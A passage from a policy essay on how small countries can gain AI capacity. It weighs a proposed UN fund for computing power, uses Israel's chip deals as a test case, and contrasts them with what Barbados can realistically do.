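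Paying for computing power could use up the fund. The Israeli deals cost an estimated $125,000 to $150,000 per chip, including buildings and equipment. The panel cites an UNCTAD count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in major discussions on AI governance. Giving each of them 1,000 chips at that price would cost $15–18 billion, and many of the chips would need replacing within a few years. Discounted access to existing clusters, plus money for data and testers, would probably help more countries per dollar.

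Tech Policy Press' *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration* makes a different objection to the fund. It argues that a country can build data centres through its own companies but gain little control, because it still relies on NVIDIA's chips, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. This is a good criticism, and Israel's supercomputer is an example. But the article calls the fund the panel's proposed response, whereas the panel attributes the proposal to the Secretary-General and says only that the fund might help. Some dependence is also worth accepting, because a clinic using a foreign model that local staff have tested is better off than one waiting for a domestic model that may never come.

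### Is Israel a fair example of a small country?

The most obvious objection to Rokach's argument is that Israel is unlike most other small countries. Its AI start-ups attracted about $15 billion in private investment over a decade, according to the Innovation Authority, and it ranks among the top five countries for founding them. It can attract four cloud companies and tens of billions of dollars in chips. By contrast, the panel reports that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

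On frontier training, this makes Rokach's case stronger. If a country with Israel's money and expertise can't assemble a frontier cluster for its own researchers, a country with much less of both won't manage it either. (Qatar's chips are an exception on hardware, but few countries have Qatar's gas revenues.)

His remedy, heavy investment in AI education, is harder to transfer to other countries. It is good advice for a country that already has strong universities and an industry to employ the graduates. A country without them would have to build the universities first, and might lose its best students to richer countries. Its clinics may also lack reliable electricity, digital records or internet access, which AI courses won't provide.

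Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, co-hosted an AI safety summit with the UN on 23 November to close the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' capacity to respond, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The panel's routes are more realistic for a country of that size than Israel's strategy. Barbados could rent compute, share experts with its neighbours and test foreign systems on local questions before its hospitals buy them. It would still depend on foreign developers to let outsiders inspect their closed models, as would Israel, even with 200,000 chips.
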